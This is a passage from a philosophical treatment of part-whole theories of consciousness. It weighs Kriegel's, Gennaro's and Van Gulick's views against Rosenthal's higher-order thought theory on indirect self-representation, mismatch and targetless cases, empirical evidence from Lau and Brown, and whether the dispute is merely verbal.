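On this suggestion, the prefrontal cortex produces a general-purpose signal with a content like "I am seeing this", and the signal is about whichever visual state it is synchronised with. An advantage of this idea is that the prefrontal cortex would not need a different signal for every shade of red. But synchrony by itself is a poor explanation of representation. V4 and the prefrontal cortex are synchronised with each other, yet V4 represents the balloon's colour and not the boy's thoughts. Synchrony also doesn't make neurons represent one another when it binds features.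 The neurons for red and the neurons for round together represent a red, round balloon, but neither group represents the other.

A defender could combine synchrony with causation. Pascal Fries proposed in 2005 that groups of neurons communicate best when their rhythms line up, because signals from one group then reach the other when it is most ready to respond. Synchrony might therefore help V4 cause activity in the prefrontal cortex and, on a causal theory of representation, help make that activity about V4. The direction of causation would also explain why M* represents M◊ and not the reverse.

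But if synchrony helps to make M* about M◊, disrupting synchrony will tend to remove the representation as well as the integration. It may then be impossible to produce the crucial case, in which both parts are intact but unsynchronized. Rosenthal also requires the higher-order thought to be about the perception, so he too would predict that the boy stops seeing red, and cross-order integration would not create the disagreement it was supposed to.

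Kriegel's argument that representation could not unite the parts of Gennaro's M supports the same conclusion. If synchrony determined what M* was about, M* would not be the same representation without synchrony. By Kriegel's test, synchrony then could not make Kriegel's own M a complex either.

Kriegel does better to say that synchrony ties together two states when one already represents the other for some independent reason. The theories then remain distinct, and the crucial case is at least possible. But M* alone now makes the boy aware of his perception, and synchrony contributes nothing to that awareness. He has to explain why the awareness affects what the boy experiences only when its timing is right. Since synchrony would depend on timing and not on content, it could also tie M* to a perception that M* misrepresents.

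## Whether representing a part is enough to represent the whole

A cook tastes a soup and finds it salty. Suppose, as Kriegel proposes, that her sensation of salt, M◊, causes an awareness of that sensation, M*, and that some process unites the two in a complex conscious state, M. M* represents only M◊, so nothing yet represents M, and strictly speaking the cook's conscious state doesn't represent itself.

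In 2007 Kriegel accepted this, and considered it an advantage of version 10 in his catalogue that it did not need self-representation. In his 2009 book *Subjective Consciousness*, he wanted more. He distinguishes the saltiness of the cook's experience from the fact that the experience is there for her. He calls the latter subjective character, explains it as her awareness of her own state, and holds that it is part of what she experiences. On his theory she experiences only what she represents. So, as Levine points out in a review of the book, something must represent M* as well as M◊. Adding a further state to represent M* would start a regress, so Kriegel proposes that M* represents the whole to which it belongs.

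### From the part to the whole

Kriegel uses a general principle about representation to get from representing M◊ to representing M. As stated in *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* (Phillips, 2014), the principle is that whenever X represents Y, and Y is highly integrated into a complex whole Z, X also indirectly represents Z. For example, a painting of the front of a house is a painting of the house. Similarly, someone looking at an apple directly perceives only the surface facing her, but it is natural to say that she thereby perceives the apple.

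Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, reads Kriegel as also requiring the part to be a decent portion of the whole. A map of the United Kingdom could not represent the world, he suggests, but a map that highlighted Germany, France and the United Kingdom could probably represent Europe. He then shows how M would come to represent itself:

1. M* directly represents M◊.
2. M◊ is well integrated into M and makes up a decent portion of it.
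3. So M* indirectly represents M.
4. M* is itself a part of M.
5. So M represents itself, in the sense that one of its parts represents the whole.
6. M* is also well integrated into M, so by representing M it indirectly represents itself.

Indirect representation plausibly needs no causal link of its own, so M* can represent itself without causing itself. Kriegel thinks that while the cook concentrates on the soup, she is also peripherally aware of her own awareness, and he uses step 6 to explain this.

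Step 6 needs more than the principle, though. The principle takes us from representing a part to representing the whole, whereas step 6 takes us from representing the whole to representing a different part. If both inferences were always legitimate, a painting of the front of a house would represent the boiler in the basement, which is as well integrated into the house as any other part.

### Half of a duet

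The first move is doubtful too. Suppose a soprano and a tenor sing a duet, and she wears a microphone that picks up only her voice. The recording, X, represents her singing, Y. Her singing is highly integrated into the duet, Z, because the singers constantly adjust their pitch and timing to each other. It makes up about half of the duet, which is surely a decent portion. The duet is also a complex by Kriegel's own test. It would not exist unless the two sang together, though either could have sung the same part alone. Listening and adjusting to each other is also more than a relation of place or time.

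The recording therefore meets every condition and should represent the duet. By the reasoning of step 6, it should also represent the tenor's singing. It seems to represent neither. The recording would be no less accurate if the tenor sang the wrong words in the second verse. It is a recording of the soprano's part, and someone who bought it as a recording of the duet could reasonably complain that it was not one.

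Kriegel might answer that people can use the recording to represent the duet. A producer who has forgotten the title could play a few bars and say, "This is the one I want to open with." But the producer's intention connects the recording with the duet, and M* has no one to make that connection. As Giustina explains in *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism*, Kriegel himself requires a conscious state to represent itself non-derivatively, meaning that its content must not depend on anyone's interpretation. The word "cat" means what it does because of how English speakers interpret it, whereas a thought about cats needs no interpreter. A painting that stands for a whole house seems closer to the word than to the thought, so we can learn little from even Kriegel's favourable examples about what M* could represent without an interpreter.

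Kriegel could instead tighten the principle to require that X represent Y *as* a part of Z. This would exclude the recording, which does not present the soprano's voice as part of anything. But whatever represents her singing as part of a duet already represents a duet. Likewise, if M* represented the cook's sensation as part of M, it would already represent M, and Kriegel would have to explain how without appealing to the principle.

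### What we see when we see an apple

The apple is a better example for Kriegel than the painting, because seeing does not depend on an interpreter. Phillips argues that the principle has counterexamples, and that we can explain why people seem to represent a whole by representing a part without using the principle or positing any indirect representation. He considers his explanation better in several ways, and concludes that Kriegel's theory of consciousness is implausible.

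Levine suggests that when a person says she sees a house because she sees its front, her visual system may represent only the front. Seeing the front then prompts a thought that represents the whole house. On this account she has two representations, each with its own object, and neither has both a direct and an indirect content.

One might object to Levine that an apple looks solid, not like a thin red shell, before anybody thinks about it. Perhaps vision itself represents a solid body, using cues such as shading. But then vision represents the apple directly, and Kriegel still has no example of indirect representation.

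In *Inscrutability and visual objects* (2017), Phillips defends a third possibility, that there is no fact of the matter about whether a visual state represents a three-dimensional body or the body's facing surface. On his view, both interpretations are equally acceptable. He compares this to W. V. Quine's view that nothing settles exactly what the words of a language refer to. If Phillips is right, "the apple" and "the apple's surface" are two ways of describing what one visual state represents, and the state does not represent the apple by representing its surface.

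Kriegel might argue that if vision can count equally well as representing the surface or the apple, perhaps M* can count equally well as representing M◊ or M. But then the cook's state would represent itself on one acceptable interpretation and not on another. Kriegel holds that a state is conscious only if it represents itself, and whether the cook is consciously tasting the soup should not depend on which interpretation we choose.

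### A picture of Steve Jobs

Coleman raises a different problem: indirect representation seems to outlast the integration it is supposed to depend on. He imagines an Apple employee who, while Steve Jobs is alive, uses a picture of him to represent the company in a presentation, unaware that he has just defected to Microsoft. Her picture still seems to represent Apple, and through Apple it represents her, since she works there. Jobs has since died, and people still use pictures of him this way. Coleman also imagines a painting that hangs inside the house it depicts. If the house burns down and the painting survives, it can still represent the house.

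He concludes that past integration may be enough. M* could then still represent M indirectly after its connection with M◊ broke, or even after M◊ ceased to exist. Indirect self-representation would not require M to be a complex, so Kriegel could not use it to guarantee that the cook has a sensation of salt whenever she seems to have one.

I don't think the examples support all of this. Apple can survive losing Jobs, and Coleman says that the two never formed a complex. He suggests that M would likewise survive the loss of M◊ and consist of M* alone. But a complex of two parts can't shrink to one part the way a company can lose a member. If M is such a complex, it ends when the sensation does, and M* can at most represent a state that no longer exists, as the painting represents a house that has burnt down. No existing state would then represent itself.

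Kriegel might also object that the picture of Jobs represents Apple only because of what the employee intends and her audience understands. This is true, but the same objection would apply to his own example of the painting of the house. Coleman has at least shown that indirect representation does not guarantee integration. If Kriegel wants consciousness to require that M◊ and M* are integrated now, he has to add this as a separate condition.

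### Representing itself by accident

Kriegel's theory also requires a conscious state to represent itself essentially, as the sentence "This sentence is written in English" does. A sentence about "the longest sentence on the page" that happened to be that sentence would represent itself only by accident. In a passage quoted in Wehinger's *Subjektivität und Selbstrepräsentationalismus*, Kriegel writes that the state must in some metaphorical sense "mean" to pick out itself. Otherwise its subject would not be aware of it as the state she is currently in.

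Indirect representation does not seem to meet this condition. Coleman's painting depicts the house it hangs in, but it would still depict that house if the owner lent it to a neighbour. It depicts its own surroundings only because it happens to hang there. Similarly, M* represents M only because it represents M◊, which belongs to M. Representing M in this way does not present it as the state to which M* also belongs.

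Kriegel could give M* a content such as "this very state". But M* would then refer to M directly, so the principle would play no role, and he would again need a naturalistic account of how a state can refer to itself.

Wehinger sees a deeper difficulty. He thinks a state could recognise a represented state as itself only if it already had some awareness of itself. If that awareness were another representation, the same question would arise about it, so he concludes that it cannot be a representation. This argument seems to take Kriegel's metaphor too literally. The word "I" refers to whoever uses it, and this requires no prior recognition of the speaker. Perhaps some mental representations work by a similar rule, although Kriegel would still need to explain how brains come to follow one.

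### The far side of the apple

Even if all these problems have solutions and M* does represent M indirectly, the cook might not experience what M* represents in this way, a worry that Kriegel credits to Paul Raymont. Suppose she sees the near side of an apple that has a bruise on its far side. If seeing the near side amounts to representing the whole apple, she represents the bruised part too, but her experience is the same as if the apple had no bruise. Levine similarly asks whether someone who sees the front of a house really experiences the whole house. He thinks that Kriegel treats this problem as fairly unimportant even though it threatens the centre of Kriegel's theory. The only reason for having M* represent M was to bring the awareness itself into the cook's experience.

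Kriegel says that awareness of one's own awareness is only peripheral, but being peripheral is different from being indirectly represented. A diner who dimly sees a waiter at the edge of her visual field still sees him directly, and would notice if he waved. Someone looking at an apple can't see its far side at all. If M* represents itself in the way that she represents the far side, the cook should have no experience of M*, not even a faint one.

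### If only the part is represented

Without the principle, M* makes the cook aware of her sensation but not of M* or M. Levine thinks Kriegel's theory would then not differ fundamentally from higher-order theory. He is right that the two agree about what the cook is aware of, since M* lies outside her awareness on both views. But version 10 still differs from Rosenthal's theory because it includes a process that unites M◊ with M*, whether or not anything represents M.

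The transitivity principle is more of a problem, as it was for Gennaro, because the cook is aware only of M◊ and not of M. A part-whole theorist could reply that people count as aware of a whole when they are aware of enough of it. In *Seeing and Perceptual Content* (2016), Phillips defends a contextualist account of seeing objects. On such a view, whether somebody counts as seeing an apple can depend on the context. A shopper choosing fruit sees the apple, while an inspector looking for bruises may say that he has seen only one side. By a standard as loose as the shopper's, the cook could count as aware of M although nothing in her represents it. This would satisfy the transitivity principle as worded, but it would not add M* to her experience.

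Whether that matters depends on whether inner awareness has to show up in experience. Giustina requires this of any satisfactory theory, though she grants that the requirement may be controversial. Kriegel argues for it by asking how else we could know that every conscious state involves such awareness. He doesn't think we could learn this by introspection. We introspect only a small minority of our experiences, too few to generalise from. They are also a biased sample, because introspecting an experience makes us aware of it, so we would find awareness there even if our other experiences lacked it.

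Levine replies that the charge of bias confuses two levels. On Rosenthal's theory, the third-order state that the cook acquires by introspecting is distinct from the second-order awareness that it reveals to her. If people find this second-order awareness whenever they introspect, in varied circumstances, they have decent evidence that it is also there when they are not introspecting. Levine's reply shows that a theorist can believe in inner awareness without holding that people experience it all the time. It does not prove that the awareness is there outside introspection, because introspecting might produce both states at once.

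In *Conscious states as objects of awareness*, Gertler (2012) questions whether people must be aware of their conscious states. She argues that Kriegel's case leaves room for a less radical view, and that his theory's central benefits do not depend on such awareness. If she is right, part-whole theorists would not need the principle of indirect representation, but they would also lose their main reason for including M* in the conscious state.

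Levine and Giustina accept the awareness but no longer try to explain it as representation. Giustina proposes that we are acquainted with our experiences, acquaintance being a direct relation that can hold only between things that exist. Coleman also rejects the appeal to representation, and holds instead that M* contains the sensation and displays it. But someone who, like Gennaro, finds no awareness of her own awareness when she is absorbed in the soup has less reason to follow them. Her account needs M* to represent M◊ and a real process to unite the two, but M itself need not be represented.

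## What happens when the parts of a conscious state disagree

A man glances at a round clock. His visual system forms a state, M◊, that represents a circle, but M*, his awareness of M◊, misrepresents M◊ as representing a square. If M◊ and M* are parts of one conscious state, M, it isn't obvious what he experiences.

Critics first raised this problem of mismatch against Rosenthal, and here it arises inside a single state. Such a mismatch differs from an ordinary illusion. If the clock looked square through a warped window, M◊ itself would represent a square, and M* would represent M◊ correctly. The mismatch also differs from some everyday mistakes about sensations. Someone who expects cola and sips orange juice may briefly find the taste unpleasant. Picciuto thinks that she misclassifies the taste before it becomes conscious, so her awareness of it need not be wrong.

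### A circle, a square or nothing

Suppose the man experiences a circle. Then M* does not affect what his experience is like, and at most makes M◊ conscious. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a state is conscious because its subject is aware of it, since he is aware of M◊ only as representing a square. A first-order theorist could also ask why M* has to represent anything to make M◊ conscious.

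If he experiences a square, M◊ has no influence. Picciuto finds this incoherent, because the state that represents a circle is supposed to be the conscious one, yet the man is aware of what seems to be a different state. The result is strange but may be possible. Richard Brown, who takes Rosenthal's side in his review of Gennaro's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that the first-order state would still guide behaviour. If the man reached up to take the clock down, his hands would open to fit a curved edge while he said that he saw a straight one. Blindsight involves a similar split between what guides a person's behaviour and what they report seeing.

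Perhaps, then, the man experiences no shape at all, because no conscious state forms when M◊ and M* disagree. But he still has a perception, an awareness of it, and whatever relation normally joins them, so anyone who gives this answer must explain why disagreement prevents consciousness. He might also sincerely report seeing a square clock, if such reports normally depend on M*.

### Kriegel's choice of the square

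In his 2009 book, Kriegel holds that M* determines what the man experiences. As Levine explains, Kriegel identifies the qualitative character of an experience with the content that M* attributes to M◊. The content M◊ actually has is only the experience's schmalitative character. The man's state is therefore schmalitatively circular but qualitatively square. When M* is accurate, the two characters coincide, and we can harmlessly say that M◊ determines what the experience is like.

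Kriegel accepts an even more extreme case, in which a conscious state lacks a certain first-order quality altogether but represents itself as having it. Coleman quotes his verdict that the experience has that quality, a result Kriegel does not find embarrassing.

This is also Rosenthal's answer, and M◊ plays no role in it either. Picciuto adds that the man's conscious state would include a representation of a circle of which he was completely unaware.

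Coleman thinks the problem also affects people whose M* is accurate. He imagines someone pressing a velvet-covered model rabbit up into a sheet of blue velvet. An observer looking down sees a rabbit shape in the sheet. If someone removes the model and the stiff sheet keeps its shape, her view stays the same, so she was never seeing the model itself. In Coleman's view, M* screens off M◊ in the same way, because the man's experience would not change if M◊ disappeared and M* remained.

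That inference seems too quick. A football fan watching a live broadcast would notice nothing if the broadcaster switched to a perfect simulation, but before the switch she was watching the match, because the match was producing the pictures. Kriegel could similarly say that people are normally aware of M◊ because it causes M*. This reply may answer Coleman, but it gives Kriegel no advantage over any version of higher-order thought theory on which the first-order state causes the thought about it.

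It would help Kriegel if integration could unite only states that agree. Picciuto argues that synchrony, Kriegel's suggested mechanism, does nothing to ensure this. M◊ could synchronize with an M* that misrepresents it as representing a square just as easily as with an accurate one. Feature binding supports Picciuto, since synchrony could not bind red to round if it required matching contents. Another mechanism would help Kriegel only if it depended on whether M* is accurate.

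### Gennaro's matching requirement

Gennaro thinks that no conscious state forms in the man's case. Gennaro (2015) explains in *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs* that M* can misrepresent M◊, but the two then fail to produce an experience. This is what he means when he says that M* cannot misrepresent M◊ within ordinary conscious experience. He rejects the square as an answer because higher-order thought theory was meant to explain consciousness by a relation between two unconscious states, and this answer explains it by only one of them.

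Gennaro allows an imperfect match between M* and M◊. M* may use more specific or less specific concepts than M◊, and several concepts in M* may combine to match one in M◊. If M* represented M◊ merely as representing something round, the man would still have an experience. Gennaro uses this allowance to discuss visual agnosia, in which people can see objects but not recognise them, and ambiguous pictures such as the vase that can also look like two faces. But nothing can be both a circle and a square, so the man's M◊ and M* do not match even partially.

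Gennaro's most careful statement of the requirement is weaker than he needs. He says that misrepresentation cannot result in an experience "reflecting incompatible concepts". Strictly, this rules out only an experience of something both round and square, so the man could still experience a square. Gennaro clearly means to rule that out too, so he needs an argument for the stronger claim.

Gennaro was replying to David Pereplyotchik, who had objected that Gennaro simply assumes that M* is accurate. Pereplyotchik accused him of an "intrinsic-ergo-accurate fallacy", inferring that M* must be right about M◊ because they belong to the same state. This would be a bad inference, since an index is part of a book and can still give the wrong page. Gennaro denies having made it. He had said only that misrepresentation "seems" harder to make sense of within a single state, and he did not want to rely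 much on this point. But if he doesn't base the matching requirement on the part-whole structure, then the structure does not explain why a mismatch prevents consciousness.

In his review, Brown similarly objects to Gennaro's claim that the content of M* determines how a person experiences things, provided that it matches the first-order state. Brown can find no reason for this condition except that Gennaro's theory needs it. He also finds it inconsistent with Gennaro's account of introspection, which allows an introspective thought to determine how a person's experience seems to them even when the thought misrepresents an accurate M*. Brown asks why a mistaken thought should determine how things seem in introspection but prevent them from seeming any way at all in ordinary experience.

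Gennaro's best defence may be his Kantian idea that M* transforms M◊ by applying concepts to it. Perhaps the concept of a square cannot organise a sensory state that represents a circle. The matching requirement would then follow from the way conscious states form. If so, a serious mismatch should leave a gap in experience. Rosenthal's disputed interpretation of change blindness counts against this prediction, because on his reading a mistaken awareness produces a mistaken experience rather than a gap.

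### Conflicting uses of one state

Van Gulick thinks that the structure of a conscious state rules out a "problematic mismatch". Kidd complains that he never explains which mismatches are problematic. Van Gulick's theory suggests part of an answer, since it has no separate M* that could represent M◊ as representing a square. And if recruitment turns a representation of a curved edge into one of a station clock, the change in M◊ need not be an error.

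But the systems that use M◊ could still disagree. Picciuto raises this possibility for Carruthers's dual-content theory. If the mind-reading system misused M◊, the state might have the contents *circle* and *seems square*. Van Gulick also makes content depend on use, so he faces a similar difficulty. Suppose the man's speech system treats M◊ as representing a square, while the systems that control his hands treat it as representing a circle. Van Gulick does not say which of them would determine his experience.

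On Van Gulick's teleosemantics, M◊ would not come to represent a square just because every system treated it as representing one on a single occasion. He needs this restriction to explain how anything can misrepresent, but it also allows every system to be wrong about M◊ at once.

### Kidd's comparison with "here"

Kidd thinks that part-whole theorists need M* never to misrepresent M◊, because even partial misrepresentation would leave M◊ with no role. But he also wants a naturalistic theory, which treats representation as the product of natural relations that could have been different, so misrepresentation must be possible in principle. He therefore looks for a kind of representation that could be wrong but never is in the actual world.

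A description is not enough for M* to represent the M◊ with which it occurs. If M* represented "the state that represents a square", it might pick out some other state or nothing at all. Kidd also rejects a view he associates with Bertrand Russell, on which the content of M* would be M◊ itself. M* could then never differ from its object, so error would be impossible in any world.

He prefers to model M* on indexicals, words such as "I" and "here" whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished an indexical's *character*, the rule that fixes its reference, from its *content* on a particular occasion. The rule for "I" is roughly that it refers to whoever is speaking, so two people who say "I am tired" follow the same rule but say different things.

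Under Kidd's proposed rule, M* represents the phenomenal qualities of whatever state occurs with it in a complex. M* has no content outside a complex, so there are no targetless cases. In the man's case, the state occurring with M* represents a circle, so M* cannot represent it as representing a square. Kidd compares this with Kaplan's example "I am here now", which is true whenever somebody says it but is not a necessary truth.

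The comparison does not give Kidd the possibility of error he wants. When the man says "I am here now" at the station, what he says would have been false if he had stayed at home. But if he had spoken the sentence at home, he would have said something true. The sentence is not a necessary truth, but that doesn't mean someone could speak it falsely in an ordinary situation. Likewise, an M* that follows Kidd's rule seems to be right wherever it occurs, which brings back the impossibility of error that he disliked in the Russellian view.

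Kidd suggests that the rule might fail in worlds very different from ours. *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, a blog post about his paper, asks what experience would be like for a creature with an empty M* in such a world. Kidd's definition of consciousness requires M to exist in our world or one appropriately similar, so he can deny that the creature is conscious. But this looks like a stipulation, and Rosenthal could just as easily stipulate that empty higher-order thoughts don't count.

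The post also argues that a higher-order theorist could borrow Kidd's semantics. A separate thought might refer to whatever visual state the man is in, just as "here" refers to wherever he is. It would then be as safe from mismatch as Kidd's M*. The complex still guarantees that M* has something to refer to, but M* can't misrepresent it because the reference is indexical, not because of the part-whole structure.

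It does this by not describing its object, which creates another difficulty. Picciuto mentions a blindfolded person who thinks, "I don't know where here is." Her "here" refers to the right place without giving her any idea what the place is like. Similarly, if M* merely points to M◊, the man might be aware of being in some state without being aware that it represents a circle. M◊ must somehow supply that further awareness. In quotational theories, M* displays M◊ as well as referring to it, which is meant to explain how.

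### When M◊ is missing altogether

Suppose M◊ disappears while M* continues, so that the man has an awareness of a visual state that no longer exists. If M is a complex of M◊ and M*, M disappears too. This seems to exclude targetless cases, and Picciuto and Kidd both give Kriegel credit for it. Coleman quotes Kriegel's remark that a targetless self-representation is "logically impossible".

But treating M as a complex rules out only an M without a target. In the abstract of a paper on his theory, Kriegel describes the connection between the monitoring state and the monitored state as constitutive and non-contingent. Yet either part of a complex can exist without the other, so M* can remain when M◊ disappears. Levine asks what the man's experience would then be like. Since Kriegel lets M* determine what experience is like even when M◊ is present, Levine sees no basis in the theory for expecting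 the experience to differ when M◊ is absent.

Coleman makes the same objection to Gennaro, and thinks the phrase "conscious state" hides the problem. The phrase can mean the vehicle that supports an experience, or it can mean what the experience is like for the subject, which Coleman counts as its content. Gennaro argues that a conscious state with a missing part doesn't exist and therefore cannot be conscious. That is true of a vehicle that needs two parts. But to conclude that the man has no experience, Gennaro has to show that only such vehicles can support experiences.

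Gennaro accepts that a frightened dental patient with no first-order pain may have something she cannot distinguish from pain, because in introspection she mistakes one of her higher-order thoughts for a pain. Coleman asks why a single higher-order thought could not have the same effect. Gennaro can reply that introspection involves at least one existing conscious state, the thought that the patient introspects. Coleman answers that in ordinary experience the higher-order thought, M*, shapes how things seem without being conscious, so it is unclear why it should matter that the thought is conscious here.

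Kriegel and Gennaro can both insist that an experience requires the whole of M, so that the man experiences nothing once M◊ has gone. But for Kriegel, this fits badly with his answer about mismatch. M◊ might fade slowly, representing the clock's shape less and less definitely until it represents no shape, while M* continues to represent the clock as square. On Kriegel's view, the man would go on experiencing a square until the last trace of M◊ vanished. The experience would then suddenly stop, although nothing that determined its character had changed. Experience could work this way, just as a duet stops when one singer falls silent, however softly she was singing, but Kriegel needs a reason to think that it does.

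Van Gulick has less trouble with targetless cases, since without M◊ there is nothing to recruit into the global state. Coleman suggests that Van Gulick could say the global state in such a case lacks the sensory quality it should have. He can say this only if the rest of the global state does not supply that quality itself, and it is harder to be sure that it doesn't if, as he claims, recruitment transforms the content of M◊.

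### Evidence from hallucinations and inattention

In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology* (2019), Lau and Brown argued that some people have experiences that their first-order states cannot explain. They took first-order visual states to be activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain, and placed higher-order states mainly in the prefrontal cortex. They were arguing mainly against the philosopher Ned Block, who defends a first-order view, but their evidence also matters for part-whole theories, which require a first-order state in every conscious experience.

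Their most dramatic example is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. People with this syndrome have vivid hallucinations of faces, objects and patterns, but are otherwise clear-headed and usually know that what they see isn't there. In the rare form, patients have damage to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Some neuroscientists think that conscious vision depends on signals returning to V1 from other visual areas. If so, these patients have vivid experiences without the relevant first-order states.

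However, none of these patients had lost the whole visual cortex, and Lau and Brown think that first-order states probably belong in the areas beyond V1. Dominic ffytche and colleagues found independent support for this in 1998, when they scanned people with Charles Bonnet syndrome. Hallucinations of colours, faces and objects went with activity in the visual areas beyond V1 that specialise in them. A part-whole theorist can therefore say that the patients' M◊ is in the surviving areas. The rare cases are much better evidence that people can have visual experiences without V1 than that they can have them without M◊.

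A second line of evidence concerns first-order states that seem too weak for the experience. Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues showed people striped patterns in places they were attending to and places they were not. The unattended patterns had stronger contrast, which made people equally accurate in both places. Yet people more often said they saw a pattern in the unattended place, whether or not one was there. When judging which way the stripes tilted, they also rated the unattended patterns as more visible. Feedback about the correct answers did not remove the bias. In a later brain-imaging study, people were more confident when activity in attention-related areas was low, although neither their accuracy nor activity in early visual areas was higher.

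Lau and Brown call this inattentional inflation. It resembles a mismatch of degree, in which M* represents M◊ as stronger than it is. On their explanation, attention makes visual signals less variable. A person reports seeing something when a signal crosses a threshold, and the brain uses the same threshold for attended and unattended places. Signals from the unattended place vary more, so they cross it more often. Lau and Brown count the threshold as higher-order because setting it requires the brain to represent the usual strength and variability of its own signals.

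On this model, when someone reports seeing an unattended pattern, her experience might still match her first-order state. The first-order signal has crossed the threshold on those trials, so it is unusually strong at that moment, even if it is no stronger on average. To show a mismatch, researchers would have to compare experience with visual activity trial by trial.

Lau and Brown also appeal to ordinary peripheral vision, which seems more colourful and detailed than the retina's limited input would suggest. They admit that this depends on introspection, and people may disagree about how the edges of their visual field look. The brain may also fill in some of the missing colour and detail at the first-order level, although Lau and Brown doubt that it could do so at a first glance.

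Lau and Brown argue that it would be outlandish to deny the reported experiences in all three cases. Someone could instead explain each case separately, for instance by attributing the hallucinations to surviving visual areas and treating inflation as a bias in reporting. They call such a response patchwork, but three phenomena with different causes may need three explanations. Higher-order theorists still cite the chapter in their favour. *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, for example, lists it among the evidence that makes higher-order thought theory one of the most promising theories available.

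An alternative in the chapter, which Lau and Brown consider without endorsing, is more useful to part-whole theorists. On this view, M◊ and M* jointly determine experience. M* would have a content such as "I am vividly perceiving what this state represents", and M◊ would supply the shape or colour. Since M* would not represent a shape of its own, it could not represent the man's M◊ as representing a square. He would experience a circle, though M* might still make it seem more vivid than M◊ warranted. Unlike Kriegel's answer, this one lets both parts contribute to the experience.

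If M◊ were missing, the man would have a sense of seeing a shape but no particular shape. Lau and Brown suggest that something like this may often happen at the edge of vision. Such an indefinite experience would not explain a patient who hallucinates a specific face, so on this view she must still have some first-order representation of the face. Part-whole theorists would also still face a version of the targetless case, because M* could produce a faint and indefinite experience by itself, without belonging to a complex.

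## Whether part-whole theories are higher-order thought theory under another name

Suppose someone has a headache and is aware of it. Rosenthal holds that this person is in two states, the headache (M◊) and a thought about it (M*). Part-whole theorists accept both states but count them as parts of one conscious state (M). Many critics suspect, for different reasons, that this changes very little. Some think the two sides disagree only about words. Weisberg thinks the part-whole structure fails to explain what its defenders introduced it to explain. Coleman thinks nearly everyone in the debate agrees about what determines the character of an experience, and that their other differences are therefore superficial.

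### Whether the disagreement is only verbal

Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that either Gennaro's view is "simply a notational variant" of higher-order thought theory, or he needs some further element to hold the parts together. If it is a notational variant, both sides accept, for example, that a person has a headache and a thought about it. They differ only in that Rosenthal calls the headache conscious, while Gennaro calls the pair conscious.

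In 2011 David Chalmers proposed testing disputes of this kind by banning the disputed term and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Here the term is "conscious state". Without it, we can still ask whether there is anything it is like for the translator in various situations. The table gives each theory's answer, assuming that part-whole theorists take an experience to require the whole of M.

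| Situation | Rosenthal | M is a sum | M is a complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| M◊ and M* occur, and some process unites them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M◊ and M* occur, but nothing unites them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only M◊ occurs | No | No | No |
| Only M* occurs | Yes | No | No |

So the two sides disagree about targetless cases even if M is a sum. If M is a complex, they also disagree about cases like the reflective blindsighter.

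All of this depends on the assumption that an experience requires the whole of M. A part-whole theorist could drop that assumption and say that a targetless thought produces an experience, but that we shouldn't call anything in such a case a "conscious state". The dispute with Rosenthal would then be verbal. But Kriegel holds that dissolving the relation between a perception and the awareness of it would destroy the experience, which is a claim about what happens to the subject rather than about what to call it.

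The situations in which the theories disagree may never arise. Weisberg and Rosenthal mention the possibility that a higher-order thought cannot form without feedback from the state it represents. If so, M* would always come with M◊ and a process linking them, and the two theories would agree about what anyone experiences. They would still be different theories, just as someone who thinks the kidneys pump the blood is wrong even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys. In the translator's case, the two sides would disagree about whether the link between M◊ and M* helps to produce the experience or only helps to produce M*.

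Philosophers have also found it hard to show that neighbouring disputes are verbal. Joseph Gottlieb argued in an article that higher-order and first-order theorists disagree only in words. In *Reply to Commentators*, written for a symposium on the article, Gottlieb (2020) says he began to lose confidence in that thesis shortly after the article came out.

### Weisberg's argument from intimacy

A part-whole theory could differ from Rosenthal's in substance and still have no advantage over it. Weisberg argued for this in 2008. His target is the claim that part-whole theories explain what Kriegel calls intimacy, a tie between a conscious state and our awareness of it that is closer than the tie between a picture and what it depicts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

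1. The translator's conscious headache and her awareness of it seem too closely tied for the awareness to get the headache wrong.
2. HOT theory cannot explain this tie because it divides the labour. The headache has the painful quality, a separate thought makes her aware of it, and the thought may be mistaken.
3. Part-whole theorists promise to restore the tie by making the awareness part of the same state.
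4. But M* still makes her aware of M◊ by representing it, so the labour inside M is divided in the same way.
5. One part of a state can misrepresent another part.
6. If M* fixes what she experiences even when it is mistaken, M◊ contributes no more to the character of her experience than it does on Rosenthal's theory.
7. So part-whole theories explain the tie no better than HOT theory does.

Weisberg, himself a higher-order theorist, concludes only that one reason for preferring part-whole theories over higher-order ones fails. The blog post *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy* points out that his argument applies to any view that divides the labour in this way, so it does not depend on the details of Kriegel's version.

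Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, defends steps 4 and 5 on more general grounds. Sensations of red, green and blue can all be conscious, so being conscious must be a different property from having any of these qualities. He sees no reason why one property could not misrepresent another, whether they belong to one state or to two. He rejects the suggestion that being conscious is related to particular mental qualities as being an animal is related to being a horse, because thoughts and desires can be conscious without having any such qualities. He adds that being an animal is in any case a different property from being a horse.

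The last point does not help him, because a difference between two properties makes error possible only if one represents the other. Being an animal is different from being a horse, for example, but it cannot misrepresent a horse. This makes no difference to the argument against Kriegel and Gennaro, who both explain awareness as representation, but it does matter for anyone who rejects that explanation.

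Rosenthal would also reject step 1, because he thinks our awareness of our own states is often inaccurate. Someone who glances at a crowd may be aware of seeing red and blue shirts but not of seeing particular shades, which her visual states presumably represent. Rosenthal counts this as misrepresentation. It seems better to call it imprecision, since "red" is true of a crimson shirt, and even Gennaro lets M* be less specific than M◊.

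His other example comes from a 2008 study by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who found that pain feels worse to people who believe someone is inflicting it on purpose. The stimulus is the same, so Rosenthal infers that the pain itself is the same and that awareness makes it seem worse than it is in one case or milder than it is in the other. But a belief about someone's intentions could change how the brain processes the stimulus before the person becomes aware of any pain. Neither example shows that the tie in step 1 is an illusion.

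The best reply to Weisberg accepts most of his argument and distinguishes what an experience is like from whether it occurs. Weisberg shows that on Kriegel's theory M◊ does not determine what the translator's experience is like, but M◊ may still help determine whether she has one. If M is a complex, her experience ends when the headache ends or separates from her awareness, whereas on Rosenthal's theory the experience could continue without the headache.

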